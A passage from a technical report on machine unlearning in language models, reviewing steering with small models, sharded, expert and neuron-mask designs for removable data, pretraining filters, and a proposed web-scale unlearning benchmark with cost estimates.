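The phrase "at scale" in the title of the MASC paper refers to efficiency and the size of the model. For their study of model size, Di Gennaro and colleagues used TOFU's 400-question forget set throughout and varied the size of the Qwen2.5 model. They first measured what the models learned in fine-tuning, before any unlearning, and fitted the curve

$$s(N) = C N^{a}$$

where $s$ is the recall score, $N$ the number of parameters, and $C$ and $a$ constants. The exponent $a$ was 0.269 for answers to the original questions and 0.111 for answers to paraphrased ones. Ten times as many parameters would therefore raise exact recall by a factor of about 1.86 and paraphrased recall by about 1.29. These trends can't continue for long, because neither score can exceed 1 and exact recall was already near that limit at 7 billion parameters.

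After unlearning with MASC or SimNPO, models of every size recalled about the same amount of the forget set, while larger models kept more of their other knowledge. This suggests that unlearning is easier in larger models, since they have more forget-set knowledge to remove but retain no more of it than smaller models.

Krishnan and colleagues, however, found that when their larger GPT-2 models stopped answering questions about a person, they kept more of their ability to complete that person's biography than the smaller models did. The two results are compatible because Di Gennaro and colleagues tested recall only with original and paraphrased questions. A large model may be better at suppressing one kind of output without losing the information behind it. This also fits the earlier finding that larger models relearn removed data with a bigger head start.

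### Steering the output with small models

A developer can also leave the large model's weights alone and adjust its predictions as it writes. Suriyakumar and colleagues call their version unlearning via contrastive decoding (UCD). They start with a small model that was never trained on the forget set and fine-tune two copies of it, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. If $P$ is the large model's probability for the next token $y$, and $A_f$ and $A_r$ are the two small models' probabilities, the new score is

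$$\log P(y \mid x) - \alpha\left[\log A_f(y \mid x) - \log A_r(y \mid x)\right]$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives a removed name a probability of 0.6 and another name 0.2. The small model trained on the forget set gives them 0.5 and 0.1, and the other small model gives both 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the removed name's score corresponds to $0.6 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.12$, so the other name, still at 0.2, becomes more likely. Where the two small models agree, the large model's prediction stays the same.

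If adding the forget set changes the small model's log-probabilities in proportion to how it changed the large model's, the right $\alpha$ reproduces the retrained large model exactly. Nobody expects the changes to be perfectly proportional, but on MUSE's news articles, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model steered by two 7-billion-parameter ones came close to the retrained model's scores. The combined system scored 36.4 on questions about the forget articles and 43.9 on questions about the retained ones, compared with 38.1 and 46.2 for the retrained model.

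Suriyakumar and colleagues then used 13-billion-parameter models to steer a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU's largest forget set. Forget quality was close to the retrained model's, and utility was about 62%, compared with 45% after retraining. They present the higher utility as an advantage, but it also means the system does not behave like the retrained model.

On a machine with eight H200 chips, gradient ascent ran on the 70-billion-parameter model, but NPO and gradient difference ran out of memory. Training the small models for UCD needed only two L40S chips, which have far less memory. This comparison reflects a university's hardware, but a company that can pretrain such a model could also run NPO on it.

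UCD moves much of the computation from training to use. Answering questions took four H200 chips instead of one, and every generated token requires about 37% more operations because two 13-billion-parameter models run alongside the large one. The small starting model must also be free of the forget data. Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Harry Potter half of MUSE because they had no suitable Llama model. For natural web text, a developer might have to pretrain a small model on the corpus without the forget set, which for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about a fifth of the computation needed for a 70-billion-parameter one on the same corpus. Using a model edited with NPO in place of the clean one also improved on NPO alone, but its results on MUSE were still far from the retrained model's.

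Financial researchers have a use for this technique that requires removing an extreme amount of data. To test whether a language model can predict markets, they might have it choose stocks as if it were 2015. If the model was trained on news from 2016, its predictions will look better than they should, a problem known as look-ahead bias. The ideal remedy is a model trained on nothing written after the test date. To approximate one by unlearning, the forget set would have to include everything written after that date, which for a recent model could be most of the corpus. Ten passes over such a forget set would take several times as much compute as pretraining.

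*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) uses the same correction as UCD and also a simpler version that bans the tokens on which the small models disagree most. The small models can even be trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it by counting how often three-word sequences occur. Trigram models take almost no computing power. On MUSE, they were better than small neural networks at blocking word-for-word recitation but somewhat worse at blocking answers to questions.

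In their main financial test, Merchant and Levy used versions of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to steer the 27-billion-parameter one. They began with 294 large US company mergers and kept 41 that the large model could recall and the small one could not. They then asked the large model which companies a buyer might consider acquiring in the coming year, as if the deal had not yet happened. With steering, the model named the real target much less often, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%, or to 75.1% with the version of steering that bans tokens.

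This is much narrower than removing everything after a date. The forget set covered about 20 known mergers at a time, and the small model had to lack knowledge of them beforehand. In a second test, on airline stocks, the researchers suppressed old company results from 2014–2016 in favour of newer ones, which is the reverse of a date cutoff. A backtest over many years would involve a very large number of facts that nobody had listed, and a small model trained on text about later events could not steer the large one away from all of them. The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model starts a list with a company name where the small models would predict a ticker symbol, the correction may be mostly noise.

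Steering takes less compute than editing the weights only if the system generates few enough tokens. Merchant and Levy derive the break-even point against gradient ascent without retain data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, two 7-billion-parameter helpers, forget and retain sets of 100 million tokens each, and ten passes of training, their formula gives 12 billion generated tokens. A backtest would probably never reach that number, but a service that generates a billion tokens a day would reach it in 12 days.

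More fundamentally, the large model still contains everything it learned from the forget set. Anyone who has its weights can run it without the small models and get the original answers, so steering can't protect a model that people can download. The developer also has to keep a second model trained specifically on the data to be removed, and Dong and colleagues warn that a leak of such a model would expose that data. If users can reach only the combined system, steering may be enough to stop an output, but it does not meet a request to remove the data's influence.

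## Training models so that data can be removed later

Post-hoc methods work on a model whose training mixed the effects of all its documents in the same parameters. A developer who expects removal requests can prepare for them before training. Some designs keep the influence of each source (any unit of data that someone may ask to have removed, such as an article or a publisher's site) in a known part of the model. Filtering is simpler, because the developer never trains the model on the unwanted text.

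### Separate models for separate data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early four-step design called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. The developer divides the training data into shards and puts each example in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the model before every new slice.
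4. When the system is in use, the models vote on each answer.

To remove an example, the developer takes the one model trained on it, goes back to the copy saved before training reached the slice containing the example, and retrains from there without it. The other models were never trained on the example, so the result is exact unlearning.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled 8 removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, and 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced this loss to about two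 points, but SISA cannot remove anything learned in that earlier training.

The speed-up shrinks as requests reach more shards. With 20 shards, 39 randomly placed requests affect $20 \times (1 - 0.95^{39})$, or about 17 shards. Removing a publisher's 100,000 articles, scattered at random, would affect all 20. Bourtoule and colleagues show that a developer who can predict which data people will ask to remove can reduce the work by grouping that data together.

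The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. If these were language models, each would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and common facts separately. If drawing a conclusion required two documents from different shards, no model would have been trained on both. The system would also have to run all 20 models to produce each token. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that sharding does not help with a model that a developer has already trained and deployed in the usual way.

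### One expert per source

A developer can avoid some of this waste by giving the separate parts a common base. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains each expert on one dataset, without access to the others.

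The experiments started with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. To add a dataset, its owner copies the public model's expert blocks and trains only the copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. The original public expert stays frozen but active during this training, so each new expert learns to work alongside it and, indirectly, alongside the others. The owner also trains a list of numbers that the router uses to select tokens for the new expert. Anyone can then assemble the full model by combining the experts and their lists, and remove a dataset by deleting its expert and list.

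Shi and colleagues first tested the design with public, maths, code and educational data. The combined model averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 but used twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, joint training scored 46.3. Separate training therefore lost some of the benefit of joint training, though the extra computing may explain part of the 3.7-point gap.

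They then built a version with eight experts and 37 billion parameters. When they deleted its news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks.

Because the rest of the model was frozen, deleting an expert removes nearly everything that training on its dataset contributed. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly because it adjusts the router's lists together after the experts are combined. A larger gap is that other datasets may contain the same material. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news articles from the public web text, but it would miss some blog posts that quote them.

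Other designs also combine the parameters outside the experts. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows that removal can still be exact if the combination is a simple average. If a shared parameter is the average of $D$ experts' values, the average without expert $d$ is

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar\theta - \theta_d}{D-1}$$

For example, the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.5. Removing 0.8 gives $(4 \times 0.5 - 0.8)/3 = 0.4$, the same as averaging the other three from the start.

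The main limit is the number of sources that can have their own expert. Each of the seven added experts in the larger FlexOlmo model has about 4.3 billion parameters. At that size, separate experts for 1,000 publishers would need 4.3 trillion parameters, and one for every Wikipedia article would be impossible. To remove a single article, the owner has to retrain the expert for that article's publisher.

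### Giving memorised text its own neurons

Units as small as single neurons can hold the memory of a single text. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, together with the parameters that produce and use it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) looked for a way to make a model store memorised text in known neurons.

The first attempt used strict separation. Text that appeared repeatedly in training could change only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the rest, the general neurons. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Removing the memorisation neurons then made the model worse on new text as well, because the general neurons had adapted to working with them even though the two groups had learned from different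 data.

Their alternative lets every text train the shared neurons. Each repeated text also switches on its own set of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks, which stay off for most other texts. The researchers tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mixing repeated children's stories into ordinary web text. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated stories and its loss on unseen ones. The model still handled new text as well as a normally trained model did. The remaining gap suggests the shared neurons had also memorised part of the stories.

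### How NULLs assigns neurons to sources

In June 2026, the same three researchers extended this idea to sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their design, NULLs, has a set of shared neurons in every layer and a larger pool of sink neurons. The shared neurons are always on, and each source has a mask that turns on a few of the sink neurons.

A program generates each source's mask by feeding the source's name, such as an article title, into a pseudo-random number generator. The same name always produces the same mask, so the developer does not have to store millions of them. Articles on similar subjects get unrelated masks. During training, the model multiplies each sink's value by 1 if the mask includes it and by 0 if not. Training is otherwise mostly standard.

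Interference during training separates facts specific to one source from facts common to many, without anyone labelling them. Suppose only one article mentions that a village bridge opened in 1911. Training on that article adjusts both the shared neurons and the article's sinks towards predicting the date. Before the article comes up again, updates from every other article partly undo the change in the shared neurons. The article's sinks are off for most of those other articles, so they keep more of the change.

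When the article appears again in training, its sinks already help to predict the date. This leaves a smaller error, so training does less to store the date in the shared neurons, and whatever they had learned of it fades. Facts that appear in many articles remain in the shared neurons because each article reinforces them there.

The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source. Training made seven passes over the text, about 32 billion tokens in all. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were on for any one article. The researchers also prevented the model from using one article to predict another when both appeared in the same stretch of training text.

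### Comparing NULLs with retraining

To unlearn an article, the researchers switched off its mask and used the mask of the most similar other article. They then tested the model on fill-in-the-blank questions, using a truth ratio that, unlike TOFU's, is higher when the model favours the correct answer.

Turning the mask off hardly changed the model's recall of facts found in several articles. It removed most facts found only in the target article, and a retrained model could also infer the remaining ones from other text. NULLs closely matched the retrained model throughout.

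Gradient ascent and NPO did much worse than NULLs. The researchers ran each on a target article for up to five passes, and recall of facts in related articles fell about as fast as recall of facts in the target article. The test did not include UNDIAL or SimNPO, so it does not show how much better NULLs is than the steadier post-hoc methods.

A second experiment removed the seven Harry Potter books. The researchers divided a web corpus into 5,000 groups by topic, treated the books as one more group and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on all 3.8 billion tokens. They also trained a reference model of the same size on the web text alone. With the books' mask off, NULLs matched the reference in its loss on the books' text and on 200 questions about the books. Given the opening words of the first novel, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the mask on and about a city council meeting with it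 off.

The researchers also searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce the books, and these prompts worked no better on NULLs than on the reference model. In a relearning test, they trained each model on some of the books' text and measured its loss on the rest. NULLs relearned at about the same speed as the reference model, while ten training steps were enough to undo NPO's unlearning.

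NULLs performed as well as an ordinary model of the same size on four general tests, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%. These scores are too low to rule out worse performance in stronger models. On Winogrande, where guessing between two options gives 50%, the two models scored 53% and 51%.

### What happens after many deletions

In these experiments, unlearning meant switching a mask off, which leaves every parameter unchanged. The researchers also mention permanent removal, in which the developer sets the parameters of a source's sinks to zero, but they did not test it or discuss the effects of many such deletions. The following calculations are this report's own.

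Any sink neuron has a 100 in 8,000 chance of being in a given article's mask. Two articles therefore share, on average,

$$100 \times \frac{100}{8{,}000} = 1.25$$

sink neurons in each layer. That is a small overlap, but with 6 million articles, each sink neuron serves about 75,000 of them. Setting it to zero for one article also removes it from all the others.

If a developer permanently deletes $n$ articles, the expected share of the pool that no longer works is

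$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)^n$$

| Articles permanently deleted | Share of the sink pool disabled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

Deleting about 55 articles, fewer than one in 100,000, would disable half the pool. Each remaining article would then have about 50 of its 100 sinks left in each layer. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, models trained with only 50 sinks per article could barely recall facts specific to those articles. Losing half of 100 sinks might be worse than training with 50, because the remaining sinks were never trained to work without the others.

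A larger pool would reduce the loss, but keeping it to 5% after 1,000 deletions would require about 1.95 million sinks per layer, over 240 times as many as in the experiment.

Switching masks off avoids this problem. A neuron disabled for one article still works for all the others, so a developer could switch off thousands of masks without damaging the rest of the pool. But the information would still be in the parameters, and anyone with the model, the mask program and an article's title could switch that article's mask back on. The relearning test on Harry Potter kept the mask off, so it did not test this attack.

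Switching a mask off, like steering with small models, may be enough for a company that only has to change what users receive, but it does not erase anyone's data from the model.

Removing several sources together may leave behind information that they share. Suppose ten articles in the forget set report the same private detail and no other article does. A model retrained without those articles would not contain the detail. In NULLs, training on all ten may have moved it into the shared neurons, where switching off the ten masks would not remove it. The Wikipedia experiment tested removing only single articles, so it does not show how often this would happen.

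The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only models with 1 billion parameters and only requests that matched a source defined before training. They have not yet found out how to fine-tune such a model into a chatbot while preserving the separation between sources. To choose a mask for each prompt, they propose a router that selects the single source whose text is most similar to the prompt, so it cannot combine sources when a question depends on more than one. When they tested the model on an article's content, they supplied the correct mask themselves.

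### Filtering documents before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant text.

Their filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model generated from WMDP's biosecurity papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, pass immediately. A small classifier determines which of the others to discard. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

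The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller set used for the last 50 billion tokens. The weak version filtered the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the smaller set, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On biosecurity questions, they did no better than guessing when the test scored each possible answer separately. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

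O'Brien and colleagues released the models and suggested using them to test unlearning methods. The unfiltered model can be the starting point and a filtered one the retrained reference. Unlike Hubble, which uses planted passages, this gives researchers a pair of models that differ in natural web text. If the discarded documents were of average length, those from the main corpus contain about 42 billion tokens, nearly 13,000 times as many as the largest forget set in MUSE.

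The size of the forget set, 8.42% of the corpus, is also a problem. By the earlier compute formula, ten passes over it and an equal amount of retain text would take about 1.7 times as much computing as pretraining. A researcher would therefore have to run the unlearning method on a small sample and see whether the effect spread to the rest.

The filtered models are also imperfect references. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same. They designed the filter to discard too much rather than too little, so the models also lack some harmless biology. They withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution, so other researchers would probably have to reconstruct the forget set with the published filter. Each pair covers one broad topic, so it cannot show what a model should still know after a single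 publisher's articles are removed.

### Filtering single words and phrases

Discarding a whole document wastes text if only one sentence is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology.

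To find medical tokens, they began with a tool that breaks a language model's internal values into thousands of features, each responding to a recognisable kind of text. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of these features, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used the labels to train a much smaller classifier that could process the whole corpus.

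They tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the medical words but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. A news report about a hospital would keep its sentences on funding and lose those on treatment.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computing, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, and both methods had a greater effect in larger models.

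The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the largest model took only about 870 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so the estimate probably depends on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. Other tests still support the general finding. The largest model with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, lost a little accuracy in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

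Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more of the medical text, but it also removes more of the useful text. Rathi and Radford also warn that larger models might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

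### Coping with missing labels

A modular design can work better when labels are missing. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model one removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes also trains the shared part of the model. Deleting a module is meant to give the same result as filtering out its subject before training, without a separate training run for every combination of subjects.

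A model's score on a subject is the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with the modular design and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. In the modular design, labelled examples first make one module good at virology, and later unlabelled examples seem to change mainly that module. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports direct evidence of this effect in a related design, where unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly updated the parameters set aside for that subject.

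The modules let a developer withhold a subject from most users and offer it to approved ones. Withholding a module does not remove all of the data's influence, because text on each subject also trained the shared part in about half of the updates. Like FlexOlmo's experts, the modules suit a limited number of broad categories. Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 categories, using topics in children's stories.

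### Which requests each design can serve

Filtering requires the developer to know what to exclude before training. This is realistic when a safety team wants to keep weapons research out of a model, or when publishers have already objected to the use of their work. Filtering does not help a person who complains after release, unless the developer retrains the model. Masks and experts can handle requests that nobody predicted, but only if the developer recorded the source of every text and chose suitable units before training.

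The table shows what a developer would do if a removal request arrived after training, assuming one expert per publisher and one mask per article.

| Request | Experts | Masks | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | Retrain the publisher's expert | Switch off one mask | Retrain the model |
| A publisher's archive | Delete one expert | Switch off all its masks, though facts repeated across articles may remain | Retrain the model |
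| A song quoted on many sites | Deleting one expert leaves the other copies | Frequently quoted lines may remain in the shared neurons | Find the copies and retrain |
| A dangerous subject | No expert matches it | No set of masks matches it | Nothing more to do if the filter already covered it |

Choosing the unit involves a trade-off. If each article has its own mask, a publisher's request may require switching off 100,000 masks. If the whole publisher has one mask, a single set of sinks has to hold everything specific to those 100,000 articles, and a request to remove one article would switch off the entire archive. Neither unit suits a person mentioned in 3,000 articles by different publishers. Switching off all those articles would remove much unrelated information and might still leave the facts about her that the articles share.

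Recording sources is also harder on the web than on Wikipedia, where every article has a unique title. A web address shows where a crawler found a text, which may be a site that copied it. Duplicates, which made up about half of RedPajama, add to the problem. If the same article appears on two sites under different source names, NULLs may store its contents as shared knowledge in the neurons that are always on. A developer could give near-identical copies the same source name, but would have to find them before training. Ghosal and colleagues found that the earlier memorisation sinks tolerated wrong labels for up to 10% of sequences, which allows for some mistakes but not for duplication on the scale of RedPajama's.

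## Designing a web-scale benchmark and what stands in the way

No benchmark published by early December 2026 combines natural web text, a known corpus, forget sets of realistic size and a retrained reference. None of the 15 benchmarks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers research up to August 25, 2026, has all four. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a November paper on a new unlearning method, still uses TOFU and MUSE. For data certain to have been in a model's pretraining set, it uses planted noise.

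The table compares seven existing tests on the four conditions. The last two columns cover features a realistic test would also need: a request in words a requester might use, and a check on near neighbours.

| Test | Natural web text | Known corpus | Size of forget set | Retrained reference | Request in ordinary terms | Near neighbours tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | No, invented authors | Fine-tuning data only | 40–400 question-answer pairs | Fine-tuning only | No | Other invented authors |
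| MUSE | News articles and novels | Fine-tuning data only | 0.8–3.3 million tokens | Fine-tuning only | No | Other news articles, Harry Potter fan wiki |
| WMDP | Research papers and code | No | 24,453 biosecurity papers, plus code | No | A subject, with sample texts | Related exam subjects, such as virology |
| RWKU | No, text written by a model | No | 200 names | No | Yes, a person's name | Yes |
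| HubbleUnlearning | No, planted book passages and biographies | Yes | Under 160,000 distinct tokens | Yes, but imperfect | No | Yes |
| CleanSlate | Yes | For the Olmo models only | 50 works, a few hundred thousand tokens | No | Yes, a list of works | Other songs and books |
| NULLs Wikipedia test | Wikipedia only | Yes | One article | Yes | An article title | Yes |

RWKU and CleanSlate start from requests that someone might make, but they have no reference model. TOFU, MUSE and HubbleUnlearning have one, but they give the method the exact text to forget. The NULLs test comes closest to combining realistic requests with a reference model, because a Wikipedia title is both an ordinary request and an exact label. Few other sites label their pages so neatly. The test's corpus also has only about 4.6 billion distinct tokens, less than a hundredth of Hubble's, and *Natively Unlearnable Large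 Language Models* leaves sources based on real takedown requests to future work.

### The nearest misses

The Deep Ignorance models, trained with and without text on dangerous biology, come closer to a web-scale benchmark than anything in the table. The model card for the unfiltered version, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists unlearning research among the purposes of the 18 released models. O'Brien and colleagues have also published the unfiltered pretraining corpus of 410 million documents. Applying the strong filter to it should recover roughly the 34.5 million documents that the filter discarded.

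A researcher could therefore assemble everything needed to test one request, the removal of this branch of biology. But that request covers far more text than any person or publisher could ask to have removed, and there is no second request to compare it with. The project also has no official forget set or scoring rules for unlearning.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) removed text by owner rather than by subject. It compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the sites whose owners had opted out of web crawling. For a single unlearning request covering all those sites, the model trained with them could serve as the original and the model trained without them as the reference. The study measured how much leaving out the data reduced performance, but did not test unlearning.

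Other researchers have used open corpora without drawing the forget set from them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, chose OLMo-2 and Pythia partly because the public data let them verify that pretraining had not included the text to be forgotten. They then fine-tuned the models on that text, which in one case was 5,000 instructions that began with "Howdy!" and had science-fiction answers. The experiment is well controlled, but it removes the difficulty that a web-scale test is supposed to measure.

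*PreUnlearn* used real Wikipedia passages but assumed that its models had trained on them, because most language models train on Wikipedia. The Training Data Extraction Challenge, which Thaker and colleagues list among the five most popular benchmarks, has 20,000 passages that models reproduce easily. These are natural texts from a known corpus, the Pile, but researchers mainly use them to test word-for-word extraction, and the set has no reference model retrained without them.

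The planted noise in *Forget What Comes Next* can be used to check removal without a reference model. Bordt and Pawelczyk had inserted random noise while pretraining a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. A test statistic computed from the model's predictions follows a standard normal distribution if the model never saw the noise, and has a positive mean if it did. A value of 5 before unlearning and 0.3 afterwards would be good evidence of removal, since the statistic exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time for a model that never saw the noise. But nothing else in the training data resembles or supports the noise, so this check cannot show what a model should still know after losing a real document.

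### A specification

The design below is this report's proposal, and nobody has tested it. It would start from an open corpus of about 500 billion tokens, such as the DCLM web collection behind both Hubble and Deep Ignorance. For each document, the builders would record the web address, the site, the crawl date, the position in the training order and the group of near-copies it belongs to. DCLM's developers removed many duplicates, so the builders would have to put some back to have enough heavily copied texts.

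The benchmark would contain 1,000 requests, ranging in size from one page to a large publisher's whole domain. The sizes in the table are based on an assumed 1,200 tokens per page, about the average in the Deep Ignorance corpus.

| Request | Number of requests | Pages per request | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One web page | 400 | 1 | 0.5 million |
| A song, poem or other short work | 250 | 100 | 30 million |
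| A person | 200 | 100 | 24 million |
| A small site | 130 | 10,000 | 1.6 billion |
| A large publisher's domain | 20 | 100,000 | 2.4 billion |

Together the requests cover about 4 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the corpus. Nearly all of those tokens come from the 150 sites, so results for the people and the songs would hardly affect a single average over tokens. Scores should therefore be averaged separately for each type of request.

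Each request needs an answer key, the list of documents that the reference models will not see. For a site, the address is enough to produce the list. For a song or a person, the builders would combine exact search, near-copy search and human checks of a sample. Participants would enter one of two tracks, one that provides only the request in ordinary words and one that also provides the answer key. A method that fails only in the first track has trouble identifying the right documents, while one that fails in both cannot remove the data even with the answer key.

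The key also has to specify whether a request means removing specific examples or a whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that these become the same task once the forget set includes every training example of the concept. A nearly complete key for a song would therefore work for both. For a newspaper's domain the two tasks differ, because other sites quote and copy its articles. The builders could include some domains twice, once with only the newspaper's own pages and once with the copies as well, and give each version its own reference.

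Within each type, the builders would sort requests by the number of copies in the corpus: one, 2 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 or more. Hubble's results suggest that many texts with a single copy will leave almost no trace, so a method that does nothing would pass. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* reports a similar problem with exact retraining, where one comparison showed little separation between the original and the retrained model. The builders should therefore publish how much each request changes the reference models' behaviour. Where the change is too small to detect, they can still use the request to measure collateral damage, but not to test whether a method removed anything.

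The probes (the questions and prompts that test the edited model) should stay hidden until a team has submitted its method. Thaker and colleagues found that fixed public questions encourage developers to fit their methods to them. The choice of questions can also greatly affect the results. When Peleg and colleagues replaced a narrower question set with SUITE's, every method they tested appeared to forget less and do more damage.

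A benchmark needs hidden probes even when it has a reference model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) built references by replaying the same training stream without the facts to be forgotten, and compared 820 candidate edits with them. It found that a model that still held some of the knowledge could score well on closeness to the reference when tested on questions used in training. This is possibly because the measure combined forget and retain questions, so a model that had barely changed could make up on the retain questions what it lost on the forget questions. The study therefore also used paraphrases not used in training or unlearning, and a sealed set of further probes.

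Participants should submit a program instead of an edited model, and the organisers should run it on requests they have kept private. If the reference models and the requests were both public, a team could train its model to imitate the reference, which no developer could do with a real request. OpenUnlearning, the framework from Dorna and colleagues, already provides much of the scoring software.

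### Sharing reference models among requests

The number of reference models largely determines how much compute the benchmark needs. Training one model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training a separate reference model for each of 1,000 unlearning requests would take $2.4 \times 10^{25}$.

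The proposal is to train 16 models instead and leave a random half of the 1,000 requests out of each one's training data, so that every request is missing from about eight models. If a coin toss decided each case, about 11 requests would be missing from three models or fewer. The builders can avoid this by including each request in exactly eight models. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight models out of 16, so every request can have its own combination.

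The table uses the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier retraining estimates.

| Training runs | Operations | A100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate references, 8 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 37 million | $73 million |
| 16 shared references, 8 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²³ | 590,000 | $1.2 million |
| 16 shared references, 1 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | 74,000 | $150,000 |
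| Original models at both sizes, trained on everything | 2.7 × 10²² | 42,000 | $80,000 |

The last three rows total about 706,000 hours and $1.4 million, three and a half times the computing the whole Hubble project used. On Hubble's 64 chips, the runs would take about 15 months. If trial runs took the same share of the computing as they apparently did for Hubble, the total might reach 1.1 million hours.

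Eight references also show how much models differ by chance. *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, a benchmark for data removal, defines the goal as matching the distribution of unlearned models to that of retrained ones, which a single reference cannot represent. Even with eight, an edited model that behaved like one more reference would have a one-in-nine chance of giving a removed fact a higher probability than all the others did, so one question cannot show at the usual 5% level that removal failed. Testers would have to combine many questions per request and account for the dependence between one model's answers.

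The design's main weakness is that each reference model lacks the data from about 500 requests, whereas a true reference for one request would lack only that request's data. Suppose two local newspapers are the only sources for a court verdict, and both are among the requests. A model trained without the first newspaper should still know the verdict from the second, but about four of the eight references for the first also lack the second. If models trained on one of the newspapers answer correctly 80% of the time and models trained on neither do so 10% of the time, the eight references average 45%. A perfect edit removing the first newspaper would score 80%, and would appear to have failed because that is far above the references' average.

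Since the builders know which requests each run omitted, they can limit the comparison to the four references that kept the second paper. This works for one or two overlapping sources, but with three, on average only one of the eight references would have kept them all. The builders could also train a few true references at the smaller size, each omitting just one request, to measure how much error the shared references introduce. Twenty such runs would cost about $185,000.

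Leaving out so many requests could also weaken a model across whole subjects. In the opt-out study, complying with site owners' wishes had almost no effect on general knowledge as of January 2025, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedical research when the excluded sites included major publishers. Each shared run omits only about 0.4% of the corpus, but the builders should still make sure that no run loses most of the large sites in one field. They should also replace the omitted text with other web pages so that every run has the same length.

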